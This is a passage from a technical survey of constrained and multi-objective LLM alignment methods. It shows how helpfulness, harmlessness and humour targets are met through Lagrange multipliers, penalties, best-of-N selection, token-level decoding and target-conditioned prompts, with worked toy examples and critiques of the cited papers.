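Raising the harmlessness target reduced the gain in helpfulness much more than raising the humour target did. Raising the humour target from 0.30 to 1.20, with harmlessness at 0.30, reduced the gain by only 0.15. Raising the harmlessness target from 0.50 to 0.95, with almost the same humour target, reduced it by 0.51. A user would have found this difference hard to guess from the targets alone. Some of the differences may be noise. Targets of 0.10 for harmlessness and 0.45 for humour gave a gain of 0.90, less than the 0.99 from targets of 0.30 on both, even though the harmlessness target was lower and raising the humour target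 appears to have little effect on helpfulness.

Huang and colleagues proved their results for any number of constraints but tested only one. They hoped to test more when suitable datasets became available. Two constraints are still few, and harmlessness and humour conflict too little to make any of the 14 requests infeasible.

### Making joint updates more stable

Retraining between corrections of λ takes time, so other researchers have tried to make continual updates reliable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses *optimistic* updates, which anticipate where the other variable is going. In its experiment, the latest slope *g*ₜ is replaced by

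$$2g_t-g_{t-1},$$

which adds the most recent change in the slope to its current value. If the model is still too harmful but quickly becoming safer, λ rises less than it otherwise would.

In the game where one player maximises *uv* and the other minimises it, this small change makes the players spiral inward instead of outward. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates increase the squared distance from the solution by 1 per cent per step. When both players use optimistic updates, the squared distance falls by about 1 per cent per step after the first few steps.

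The full method keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and the multiplier. It first computes the predicted versions, then uses the predicted multiplier to update the actual policy and the predicted policy to update the actual multiplier. The paper proves that the policy and multiplier themselves, not only their averages over the updates, converge to the solution at a geometric rate. The theorem requires bounded rewards, at least one policy that exceeds every floor, and a reference model that gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

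That result applies to policies that can take any form, and for those one could also find λ by minimising the dual function directly. The version for networks is more relevant but weaker. It guarantees only that training converges to a neighbourhood of the solution, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability of an answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so this minimum is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The theorem therefore gives little information about how close a real model will come to its target.

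The paper's experiment used Alpaca-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and the Safe RLHF reward models, with a single limit of zero on the average cost. Optimistic updates met the limit and kept a competitive reward, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. The paper reports both results only in plots. The step sizes were deliberately large, to make the ordinary updates unstable. This is a fair test of robustness, but it doesn't show that optimistic updates beat well-tuned ordinary ones, or that they come closer to a target than measuring and retraining.

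### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Du and colleagues reduce the number of models that a developer has to train. Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the final language model. Their method, PD-DPO, first trains a language model for helpfulness with DPO, then trains the final model on comparisons of harmfulness, using the helpful model in place of the reward model. If *y*ₛ is the safer answer, *y*ᵤ the less safe one and π_r the helpful model, their loss for the second stage simplifies to

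$$-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right).$$

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary DPO on safety comparisons, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the penalty coefficient, so a higher λ reduces the penalty for departing from the helpful model. This form agrees with the earlier result that a developer can start from a model tuned for helpfulness and make the smallest change that meets the floor.

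To find λ, PD-DPO estimates the current model's average cost and adjusts λ after each round of training. In the theoretical version, several people label each sampled answer as safe or unsafe. An answer with cost *c* is assumed to be labelled "unsafe" with probability σ(*c*), so a cost of zero means that half of the annotators would call the answer unsafe. Comparisons alone would not define this zero point. The algorithm estimates the cost from the share of "unsafe" labels, but the estimate is minus infinity if every annotator calls the answer safe. For an answer with a cost of −4, ten annotators would all do so 83 per cent of the time. The method would therefore need a great many labels per answer, or some limit on the estimates.

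The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds of training, not to the last one. If the model had a safety of 0.65 in half of the rounds and 0.95 in the other half, its average would meet a floor of 0.8, but the last model might have either value. The error bound also includes the number of possible prompts and answers, which is enormous for text. The bound is smaller when the comparisons cover the relevant answers well, and a variant of the method removes the dependence on coverage by collecting new comparisons where there are few. Latham and Moharrami also use a fixed set of comparisons, but they certify before training that the floor is feasible.

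Du and colleagues tested PD-DPO with Alpaca-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF data, but mostly with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. These runs have no target level, so they show how good a trade-off the method achieves but not whether it can meet a target. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, PD-DPO scored better than all the other methods. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3, a later Safe RLHF model, did better than PD-DPO. Beaver-v3 needs more memory to train, but its result suggests that alternating updates can work well when developers tune them carefully. The scores came from reward models built by the same project as Beaver-v3, which may have given it an advantage.

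A second version of PD-DPO started from the model with λ at 2 and adjusted λ using an existing cost model. Less than an hour of further training on four processors improved the scores considerably. Du and colleagues present these results as a comparison with other methods, so the results don't show how precisely the adjustment reaches a stated ceiling.

### A fixed penalty for falling short

A developer can also keep the penalty fixed and still aim for a level, if the penalty applies only below the floor. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of a changing multiplier. The general idea comes from the theory of exact penalties. For a single floor *b* on reward *r*₁, the developer would maximise

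$$J(\pi) - \rho\,\max\big(0,\; b-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_1]\big),$$

where *J* is the main reward minus the KL penalty and ρ is the fixed penalty rate. If ρ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier λ\*, the solution is exactly the one with the floor. The proof takes one line. By strong duality, a policy that misses the floor by some amount can improve *J* by at most λ\* times that amount, so a penalty of ρ times the amount cancels the gain.

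The developer therefore needs only an upper limit on the multiplier, not its exact value. In the toy case, a simple bound gave an upper limit of 7.7, while the true value was 2.68. If the developer used 7.7 as an ordinary weight on safety, the model would reach a safety of 0.998 and lose more helpfulness than the user intended. If the developer instead used 7.7 as a penalty on the shortfall alone, safety would be exactly 0.8. A penalty rate that is too low leaves safety below 0.8. With ρ at 2, safety stops at 0.67, the same as with an ordinary weight of 2.

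The disadvantage is that the penalty pushes safety up at the full rate of ρ just below the floor and not at all just above it. Because training estimates the average from a limited batch of answers, noise can switch the penalty on or off from one step to the next, and a very large ρ makes each switch more disruptive. The developer also has to apply the penalty to the average, not to each answer. If the penalty in the toy model were 7.7 times the amount by which each answer fell below 0.8, only A would incur one, of 6.16. Safety would then rise to 0.99, because a very safe answer could no longer offset an unsafe one.

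## Can the levels be met without retraining the model?

Training builds a target level into the network, so a user who wants a different level needs further training. A developer can instead leave the network frozen and steer its output, either by generating several complete answers and returning the one with the best combination of rewards, or by adjusting the probability of each next token while the model writes. Choosing among complete answers has met stated levels in experiments, provided the frozen model already produces good enough answers fairly often. Adjusting token probabilities can take the model further from its usual behaviour, but the adjustments correspond less closely to the target level.

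### Choosing among complete answers

LARA applies best-of-N to the score *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is helpfulness and *c* is harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tests this with 20 draws per prompt on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. At the calibrated λ, both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B stayed within their harmfulness ceilings. In the paper's plots, the models exceeded the ceiling when λ was smaller and were less helpful than they could have been when it was larger. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also stayed within its ceiling at the calibrated λ.

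The calibrated value was deliberately cautious. For Llama it was 0.6, but interpolating between the measured costs suggests that about 0.42 would have met the ceiling of −4. Selection also can't lower the cost much, since going from no penalty to a λ of 17 reduced the average by only about one point.

Best-of-N with a λ of 0.6 competed with some trained models. Separate reward and cost models scored the answers to 1,024 test prompts, and best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model on preference pairs adjusted for safety, and about as harmless. With λ at zero, the best-of-N answers were highly harmful, and with λ at 2 they lost helpfulness for a marginal gain in harmlessness. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall. GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods in broadly the same order, although its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with λ.

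A developer who wants every answer, not just the average, to reach the level can discard the candidates that fail a safety model and return the most helpful of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies unsafe answers that pass the learned safety model. In the toy case, the unsafe answer A is also the most helpful, so the procedure returns A whenever a copy of it passes. If the safety model wrongly passes 2 per cent of unsafe answers, this happens 18 per cent of the time with 20 draws and 63 per cent with 100, so drawing more candidates makes the system less safe.

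### Is best-of-N the constrained optimum?

LARA's paper says that its multiplier, used with best-of-N, "corresponds directly to the expected-cost constrained optimum". This is true of the tilted policy, which leaves some probability on lower-scoring answers, depending on β. Best-of-N is a different policy because it always returns the highest-scoring answer in the batch, whatever β is, and *N* determines how far the model moves from the reference.

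In the toy case, the calculated λ of 2.68 ranks B above C and C above A. Best-of-N therefore returns B if the batch contains B, C if it contains C but not B, and A only if every draw is A.

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| Best of 2 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Best of 3 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Best of 5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
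| Best of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

No *N* gives a safety of 0.8 at this λ. With 20 draws, adjusting λ doesn't help either. Best-of-20 almost always returns whichever ranks first, which is A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1, so safety jumps from about 0 to about 1 as λ passes 1. With many prompts, the jumps come at different values of λ, so average safety changes more smoothly and can reach 0.8. But that average may come from some risky prompts getting unsafe answers nearly every time and others getting safe answers nearly every time.

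Choosing from a short list causes a similar problem in *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026), which picks one of several prompts to steer a frozen model on each query. A safety threshold can select prompts that no weight on safety would, although the paper argues that raising the threshold is equivalent to raising an implicit weight. Suppose three prompts have utility and safety of (1, 0), (0.2, 0.7) and (0, 1). A threshold of 0.7 selects the middle one, but at any weight on safety, one of the other two has a higher weighted total.

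Several results show when best-of-N is close to the tilted policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) assumes that each step depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text, and that the reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring steps. With *e*^(*m*δ) draws for an answer of *m* tokens, where δ is the divergence allowed per token, the KL divergence per token between the two policies tends to zero as *m* grows.

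A system that draws 20 answers is far from meeting these conditions. At a δ of 0.05, a 200-token answer needs about 22,000 draws. A gap of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over the whole answer. Safety is also not a simple sum over tokens, since one dangerous sentence can make an otherwise harmless reply unsafe.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find when the two policies are identical for a single choice. In the notation used here, with *s* for the total score and *b* for its maximum, the share of the reference model's answers that score at most *l* must be

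$$P(s\le l)=\exp\left(\frac{l-b}{\beta(N-1)}\right), \qquad l\le b.$$

Text is discrete, so it can satisfy this only approximately. Changing λ also changes the distribution of total scores, so a match at one target level will generally not hold at another.

For a particular model, the gap between the policies is easier to measure than to predict. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses an identity that, with β as the penalty coefficient and π_N as the best-of-N policy, reads

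$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\|\pi_\lambda)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[s]}{\beta}.$$

If best-of-N diverges no more from the reference model than the tilted policy does, the gap is at most the shortfall in total score divided by β. For best-of-2 in the toy case, this limit is 0.17, and the true gap is 0.04. A developer can check the condition using the bound ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* on the divergence of best-of-N from the reference, which Balasundaram and Rameshwar take from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). With 20 draws, this bound is 2.05, so the guarantee covers only targets that require a fairly large change to the model.

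### Closing the gap

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws *n* answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to *e*^(*s*/β), where *s* is the answer's score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains that variants of this kind connect ordinary best-of-N with the tilted policy. As β falls towards zero, the method always returns the highest-scoring answer, and as *n* grows, the result approaches the tilted policy.

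The soft version needs few draws to come close to the tilted policy when no answer has an extreme weight. For non-negative scores, its expected score with *n* draws falls short of the tilted policy's by a fraction of at most *M*/(*M* + *n*), where *M* is one less than the ratio of the largest possible weight to the average weight. In the toy case *M* is 1.14, so 20 draws limit the shortfall to about 5.4 per cent. The actual shortfall is under 1 per cent, and safety is 0.79. If the best answer had 1,000 times the average weight, the same guarantee would take about 17,500 draws.

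*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead samples the number of draws from a Poisson distribution and still returns the highest-scoring answer. It calculates that the excess KL divergence over the optimal tilted policy is at most 0.007. This bound cannot hold for every distribution of scores, because picking the maximum depends only on the ranking of the answers, while the tilt also depends on the gaps between their scores.

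A simpler remedy is to keep best-of-N and calibrate λ for it directly. The developer stores batches of *N* scored answers, finds the winner of each batch at a trial λ, and averages the winners' costs. Bisection works here too. If *y* wins a batch at λ and *y*′ wins at a higher λ′, adding the two inequalities that make them winners gives

$$(\lambda'-\lambda)\,\big(c(x,y)-c(x,y')\big)\ge 0,$$

so the winner's cost never rises with λ. This is also what LARA's own calibration becomes as β tends to zero, if the batches are the same size in calibration and in use. LARA used 20 answers for both, which may be why its ceilings held even though best-of-N is not the tilted policy.

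### Steering the next token

The tilted policy assigns a probability to a complete answer on the basis of its final score, but a model writes one token at a time. To follow the tilted policy exactly, the decoder would have to choose each token *z* after the text so far, *u*, with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(z\mid x,u)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,u)\,\frac{V(uz)}{V(u)}, \qquad V(u)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,u)}\big[e^{s(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

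*V* averages over every way the reference model might finish the answer. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with the number of remaining tokens, so calculating *V* exactly is intractable.

Token-level methods replace *V* with something easier to compute, often the exponential of the average final score. Suppose that A and B in the toy case both begin with "Sure" and C begins with "Sorry". The reference model begins with "Sure" 80 per cent of the time and then gives A in five cases out of eight. At a λ of 2.68, the average total score after "Sure" is 2.63, just below the 2.68 after "Sorry". A decoder that uses these averages begins with "Sure" 79 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the tilted policy. The average undervalues "Sure" because it doesn't account for the decoder also steering the rest of the answer towards B, which scores 3.68. Safety ends at 0.81,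 and helpfulness at 0.98 instead of 1.04.

The error is small here, and using averages lets a developer train one predictor for each reward and combine them at any λ, whereas a predictor of *V* would be right for only one λ. This works because the average of *r*₀ + λ*r*₁ is the average of *r*₀ plus λ times the average of *r*₁.

LARA's paper passes the same calibrated λ to three token-level decoders and calls the result a heuristic. ARGS scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on finished ones. PARGS trains a reward model on unfinished answers, assuming that the beginning of a preferred answer is also preferable. CD-Q predicts the expected final reward. In the Llama tests scored by reward models, all three were more harmless but less helpful than the fine-tuned model they started from. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three, which fits its more principled way of scoring unfinished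 text. All three used a guidance weight of 2, equivalent to a β of 0.5, so the calibrated λ suits them only if it was calibrated with the same β.

Most token-level methods still take weights from the user. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), for example, uses a preference vector to set the relative importance of each objective.

### Satisficing at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* takes levels instead. Its method, SITAlign, borrows the idea of *satisficing* from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people often settle for good enough on most criteria and do not try to maximise them all. The user names one reward to maximise and a threshold for each of the others. At each token, SITAlign does the following:

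1. Sample ten candidate tokens from a baseline model.
2. For each candidate, estimate the expected final value of every reward by completing the answer.
3. Calculate a multiplier for each threshold.
4. Choose among the candidates with the tilted probabilities.

The threshold applies to the expected final reward at every step of every answer, so it is much stricter than a floor on the average. In the toy case, suppose the reference model completes the answers in step 2. The expected safety after "Sure" is only 0.375, so with a floor of 0.8 the decoder must choose "Sorry" 68 per cent of the time. When it chooses "Sure", it must apply the floor again to choose between A and B. Safety ends at 0.94, and helpfulness falls to 0.38. SITAlign's main remedy is to complete the answers with models already aligned to the relevant reward, which raises the estimated safety of "Sure". *On Almost Surely Safe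 Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) handles limits on individual answers differently, by tracking how much of the cost budget remains and choosing each token accordingly.

SITAlign calculates its multipliers with a single formula, because the paper considers an iterative search too slow during decoding. The derivation replaces the logarithm of the normaliser in the dual function with a quadratic approximation of the normaliser itself. For one threshold *b*, with β at 1 and *Q* for the expected final reward, the formula becomes

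$$\lambda \approx \max\left(0,\;\frac{b-\mathbb{E}[Q]}{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}\right).$$

If the baseline in the toy case is already tuned for helpfulness, the formula gives 2.71, very close to the exact 2.68, but the agreement is a coincidence. Adding 10 to every safety score and to the floor leaves the request unchanged, yet the formula then gives 0.006 and safety stays at 0.22. Expanding the logarithm would instead put the variance of *Q*, which the shift does not affect, in the denominator. That version gives 3.46 with or without the shift, for a safety of 0.90. Bisection over ten candidates would give the exact answer and take negligible compute compared with completing ten answers.

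The paper's theorems bound losses in the Lagrangian, where extra helpfulness can make up for missing safety, so they do not guarantee that the thresholds hold. In the toy case, a policy that gives A 30 per cent of the time and keeps the optimal ratio of B to C falls 0.1 below the floor, yet its Lagrangian is only 0.03 below the optimum. The bound for approximate multipliers assumes only that the error is no larger than the largest possible multiplier, so it does not shrink as the approximation improves.

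The main text also gives a bound of (1/α + *T*/β)Λ*r*_max on the divergence from the reference model, where α is the penalty coefficient for the baseline, *T* the number of tokens, Λ the size of the largest multipliers and *r*_max the largest reward. The proof has 1/(β*T*) in place of *T*/β. For 100 tokens, with the other quantities at 1, the two versions give 101 and 1.01. The main text's version is more plausible because every token can add to the divergence, but a bound of 101 is too loose to be useful.

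The experiments covered three tasks, each with a different 7-billion-parameter model: helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, helpfulness with a threshold on humour, and summary quality with a threshold on faithfulness. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the baseline's. Each threshold was the level at which SITAlign won or tied half of these comparisons on the constrained quality (−12 for harmlessness). At these thresholds, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than that of MOD, a decoder that uses weights, in the harmlessness task and about 10 per cent higher in the humour task.

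However, MOD did better on the constrained qualities, so SITAlign's advantage came at a lower level of harmlessness. A fairer test would have lowered MOD's weight on harmlessness until MOD also won or tied half of the comparisons. Raising SITAlign's threshold made answers more harmless and less helpful until harmlessness levelled off, so the threshold works as a control. But we can't tell from win rates whether the average reward reached the number the user stated.

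### Choosing a block at a time

A decoder can also work with blocks of several tokens. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) sample several candidate blocks, predict the final rewards after each, and keep the best block before continuing. With blocks as long as the whole answer, this is a form of best-of-N, and with single-token blocks it is token-level steering, which needs a prediction for every candidate at every token.

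RMOD, a method from Son and colleagues, maximises the lowest of the rewards without taking weights or levels from the user. This amounts to raising a shared minimum for all the rewards as high as the KL penalty allows. At every block, RMOD finds the weights by solving a convex problem with repeated small updates, which they report adds minimal overhead. The same updates could find the multipliers for minimum levels set by the user, which weakens SITAlign's case for a one-step formula.

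Selecting block by block also lets the decoder move further from the reference model for the same amount of generated text. Choosing the best of 20 complete answers allows a divergence of at most 2.05, while splitting the answer into ten blocks and choosing the best of 20 for each allows up to ten times as much. If the predicted rewards are accurate, block-wise selection might therefore meet a ceiling such as −5, which LARA could not meet with 20 complete answers.

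### The price of a question and of a new target

Best-of-20 generates 20 answers for every question and scores each of them on every reward. Training takes a lot of compute once, but afterwards each question needs only one answer. Huang and colleagues trained a model in about 15 hours on one processor. If that processor could generate ten answers a second, it could have produced 540,000 answers in the same time. Best-of-20 generates 19 extra answers per question, so it would use more compute than training after about 28,000 questions, or sooner if scoring is included. The 20 answers can be generated in parallel, so the user need not wait 20 times as long.

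SITAlign needs far more computation if it completes answers by sampling. For a 100-token answer with two rewards, ten candidates per token and one completion per estimate, it generates about 99,000 extra tokens, around 50 times as many as best-of-20. A trained value model avoids this sampling. LARA's version of CD-Q predicts the values of all possible next tokens in one pass, but the developer has to train such a model for each reward, even though the language model needs no retraining.

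When users want different levels, best-of-N needs only a new λ for each target. Computing it from stored scores takes seconds, and one frozen model can serve every user. Token-level decoders with separate value models are just as flexible, and SITAlign needs only the new threshold. A model trained for one λ needs another training run for each new target. At 15 hours per run, ten targets would take more than six days and leave the developer with ten models to store.

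## Can one model take the requested levels as input?

A developer can train one model to follow requested levels written in the prompt. During training, each prompt includes the scores of the answer the model has to learn, and afterwards the user replaces these with the scores they want. Changing the target then requires only a new prompt, without a new multiplier or further training. Experiments show that the answers usually move in the requested direction, but there is much less evidence that they reach the requested level.

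### Learning from scored answers

In the simplest version, the developer scores every answer in a dataset, adds the scores to its prompt, and fine-tunes the model to produce the answer. If training succeeds, a request for scores *g* returns the kinds of answer that had those scores in the data:

$$\pi(y\mid x,g)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\,r(x,y)=g\,],$$

where π_data gives the frequency of each answer in the data, and the last factor is 1 if the answer has the requested scores and 0 otherwise.

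In the toy case, suppose that the training answers come from the reference model and the prompt states only a safety score. When the prompt requests a safety of 1, the trained model returns B 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent, the same ratio as in the reference model. Helpfulness averages only 0.6, because training does not favour the more helpful of the two safe answers. A request for 0.8 matches no training answer, since every answer scores 0 or 1. To average 0.8, the system would have to request 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, which gives the same policy as the multiplier for an exact average. The score in the prompt is therefore a target for each answer, and an average target has to be translated into a mix of requests.

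Dong and colleagues introduced an early version, SteerLM, in 2023. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers train one model on human ratings to predict an answer's attributes, use it to label a larger dataset, and fine-tune the language model on the labelled answers. *HelpSteer* rates each attribute from 0 to 4. As a baseline, *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses prompts that list attributes and levels.

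*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's training does not explicitly make the answers match the requested values. The paper's revised method samples several answers from the trained model and shifts probability towards those more likely to have the requested attributes. SteerLM can also produce less fluent text. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation moved far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model would assign the text a low probability.

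*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaces ratings with scores from reward models. It rescales each reward to mean zero and standard deviation one, and writes the result into the prompt to one decimal place. Training took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several rewards.

The most desirable combinations of scores are rare in the data. Suppose two rewards follow independent bell curves, with scores measured in standard deviations and rounded to one decimal place. About one answer in 630 would be average on both, but only one in 34,000 would be two standard deviations above average on both. If the rewards conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the last figure falls to one in 1.6 million. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the partly trained model answers prompts that request the highest score on all rewards but one.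 They score these answers, discard those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and train on the rest.

In Rewards-in-Context, the user gives each reward a weight, and a formula converts the weights into requested scores. In the simplest version for two rewards, the formula requests the highest score in the training data for any reward with a weight of at least one half. For a reward with a smaller weight *w*, it requests a score that is a fraction 2*w* of the way from the lowest to the highest. Weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety therefore request maximum safety and helpfulness 60 per cent of the way up. Equal weights request the maximum of both. In the toy case, that is helpfulness of 2 and safety of 1, a combination that no answer has. The requested scores steer the model, but its answers won't necessarily reach them.

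Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *UC-MOA* that language models read numbers unreliably and may fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. They replace the scores with a symbol for one of several functions that combine the rewards in different ways. The symbol may be easier for the model to follow, but the prompt no longer states a target level.

### Penalising the distance from the request

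Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, add a penalty for missing the requested score. They fine-tune the model on labelled answers, then train it on comparisons with DPO. On each quality the user controls, an answer loses points equal to the distance between its score and the requested score. On every other quality, it gains its full score. In the toy case, if the user requested a safety of 1, B would score higher than C because helpfulness still counts. An answer that is safer than requested also loses points.

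Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with requested levels from 1 to 5 and tested it by requesting the highest level for one quality at a time. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10 on a separate benchmark for each quality.

| Request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty of 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
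| Harmlessness of 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| None (Curry-DPO, a variant of DPO) | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |

The request clearly works as a control, but asking for more of one quality can substantially lower the others. Changing the request from maximum helpfulness to maximum harmlessness lowers helpfulness by three points. The paper's headline average of 7.69 combines the best score from each column, so it applies only if someone picks the right request for each kind of prompt. No single request had a higher average than Curry-DPO.

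*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by the squared distance between their score on a single reward and a requested score. A pair of answers that score 9 and 8 becomes two comparisons, one in which the prompt requests 9 and the first answer wins, and one in which it requests 8 and the second wins. The model therefore also learns from good answers that lost the original comparison. In use, the prompt always requests the highest possible score, even if few training answers had it. The method improved on ordinary DPO across several models and benchmarks, which suggests that some extrapolation along one reward is possible.

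Squaring the distance for each answer has a side effect when the user cares about the average, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-r)^2\big] = \big(g-\mathbb{E}[r]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r).$$

The second term penalises variation between answers. Suppose the requested safety in the toy case is 0.8. A policy that gives A 20 per cent of the time has the right average safety, but its mean squared distance from the target is 0.16. A policy that never gives A has a mean squared distance of 0.04, so training would push the model towards it even though its average safety is 1.

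### Multi-Objective Control

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, apply the squared distance to the average instead. In their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the user supplies a vector *p* with one non-negative entry for each of the *N* rewards. The entries add up to one. MOC aims to raise all the rewards while keeping their averages *R̄*ₖ close to the vector:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\bar R_k-p_k\big)^2\le\phi.$$

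Enforcing this separately for every vector would be too expensive, so MOC turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises

$$c_1\sum_{k} p_k J_k \;-\; c_2\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big(\bar R_k-p_k\big)^2-\phi\Big),$$

where *J*ₖ is the usual reinforcement-learning objective for reward *k*. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and put a randomly chosen vector before each one.
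2. Generate an answer to each prompt and score it on every reward.
3. Choose *c*₁ and *c*₂, which are non-negative and add up to one, to make the combined update as small as possible. In the exact version of this calculation, the result improves both parts of the objective unless no such update exists.
4. Update the network with PPO.

MOC approximates the third step from the rewards instead of computing a separate gradient for each one, so it needs about as much compute as training on a single reward.

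When the averages are outside the tolerance, the weight on reward *k* is, up to constant factors, *c*₁*p*ₖ + *c*₂(*p*ₖ − *R̄*ₖ). Like a multiplier, this weight rises when the reward falls short. But a multiplier accumulates past shortfalls and keeps its value once the policy reaches the target, while MOC's extra weight falls to zero when the shortfall does.

The entries of the vector are targets for normalized rewards. MOC subtracts a running average from each reward, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. An entry of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a reward 0.4 standard deviations below the running average, and an entry of 1, the highest possible, corresponds to the average itself. Since the entries add up to one, the user can raise one only by lowering another. The reward level that an entry corresponds to also changes as the running average changes.

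The tolerance is also generous. He and colleagues set φ to 0.1 and trained on 11 vectors for two rewards, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. A model that ignored the request and always scored 0.5 on both normalised rewards would satisfy the constraint for seven of the 11 vectors.

A simple game shows how the penalty can improve on a weighted sum alone. An agent spends its time fishing or gathering wood, and the two rewards add up to 100 however it divides the time. As with the straight front in the toy case, if the weights are unequal, the weighted sum is highest when the agent does only one of the two. Training on weighted sums mostly led to such one-sided results, whereas MOC's agent divided its time roughly as requested.

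For the main language experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a single GPU, using small reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared MOC with three alternatives: Rewards-in-Context, a separate model for each of five reward weightings, and Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of models trained on one reward each. Rank correlation measures how closely the balance between the rewards follows the order of the requests, where 1 is a perfect match. Hypervolume is the size of the region of reward combinations that the models match or beat.

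| Method | Rank correlation, humour and helpfulness | Rank correlation, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.10 | 8.91 |
| Separate models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.77 | 9.05 |

MOC's main advantage is the quality of its trade-offs, since two of the other methods also put the requests in the right order or nearly so. MOC's control was weaker with three rewards. The rank correlation between the entry for a reward and its score averaged 0.66 and was 0.51 for helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.33.

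MOC also followed vectors that it had not seen in training. But the training vectors included the extremes, (0, 1) and (1, 0), so every new vector lay between vectors used in training. The test shows that the model can interpolate, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

They also removed each part of the objective in tests on Qwen2.5-7B. The full method had a rank correlation of 0.96 and a hypervolume of 10.9. Without the penalty for distance, these fell to 0.56 and 6.3. With only the penalty, they fell to 0.02 and 1.9, so training the model only to match the requested vector gave almost no control. The normalisation may explain the low hypervolume. If the running average keeps up with the model, normalised rewards average about 1, while the requested entries average 0.5, so the penalty mostly pushes rewards down. The near-zero rank correlation is harder to explain.

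None of these measures shows whether the model reaches the requested level. If moving the request from 0 to 1 raised safety in even steps from only 0.50 to 0.60 and lowered the other reward, the rank correlation would still be perfect.

### Measuring how far an answer misses

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure the distance itself. They asked language models to rewrite texts and described each text by measurable qualities, such as reading difficulty and formality, on scales from 0 to 1. If *z*₀ describes the original text, *z*\* the requested text and *ẑ* the result, the *steering error* is the distance between *z*\* and *ẑ*. They split it into a part along the requested change and a part at right angles to it:

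$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\|(z^*-\hat z)_{\parallel}\|}{\|z^*-z_0\|}, \qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\|(z^*-\hat z)_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}.$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshoots or undershoots, relative to the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the change the model actually made.

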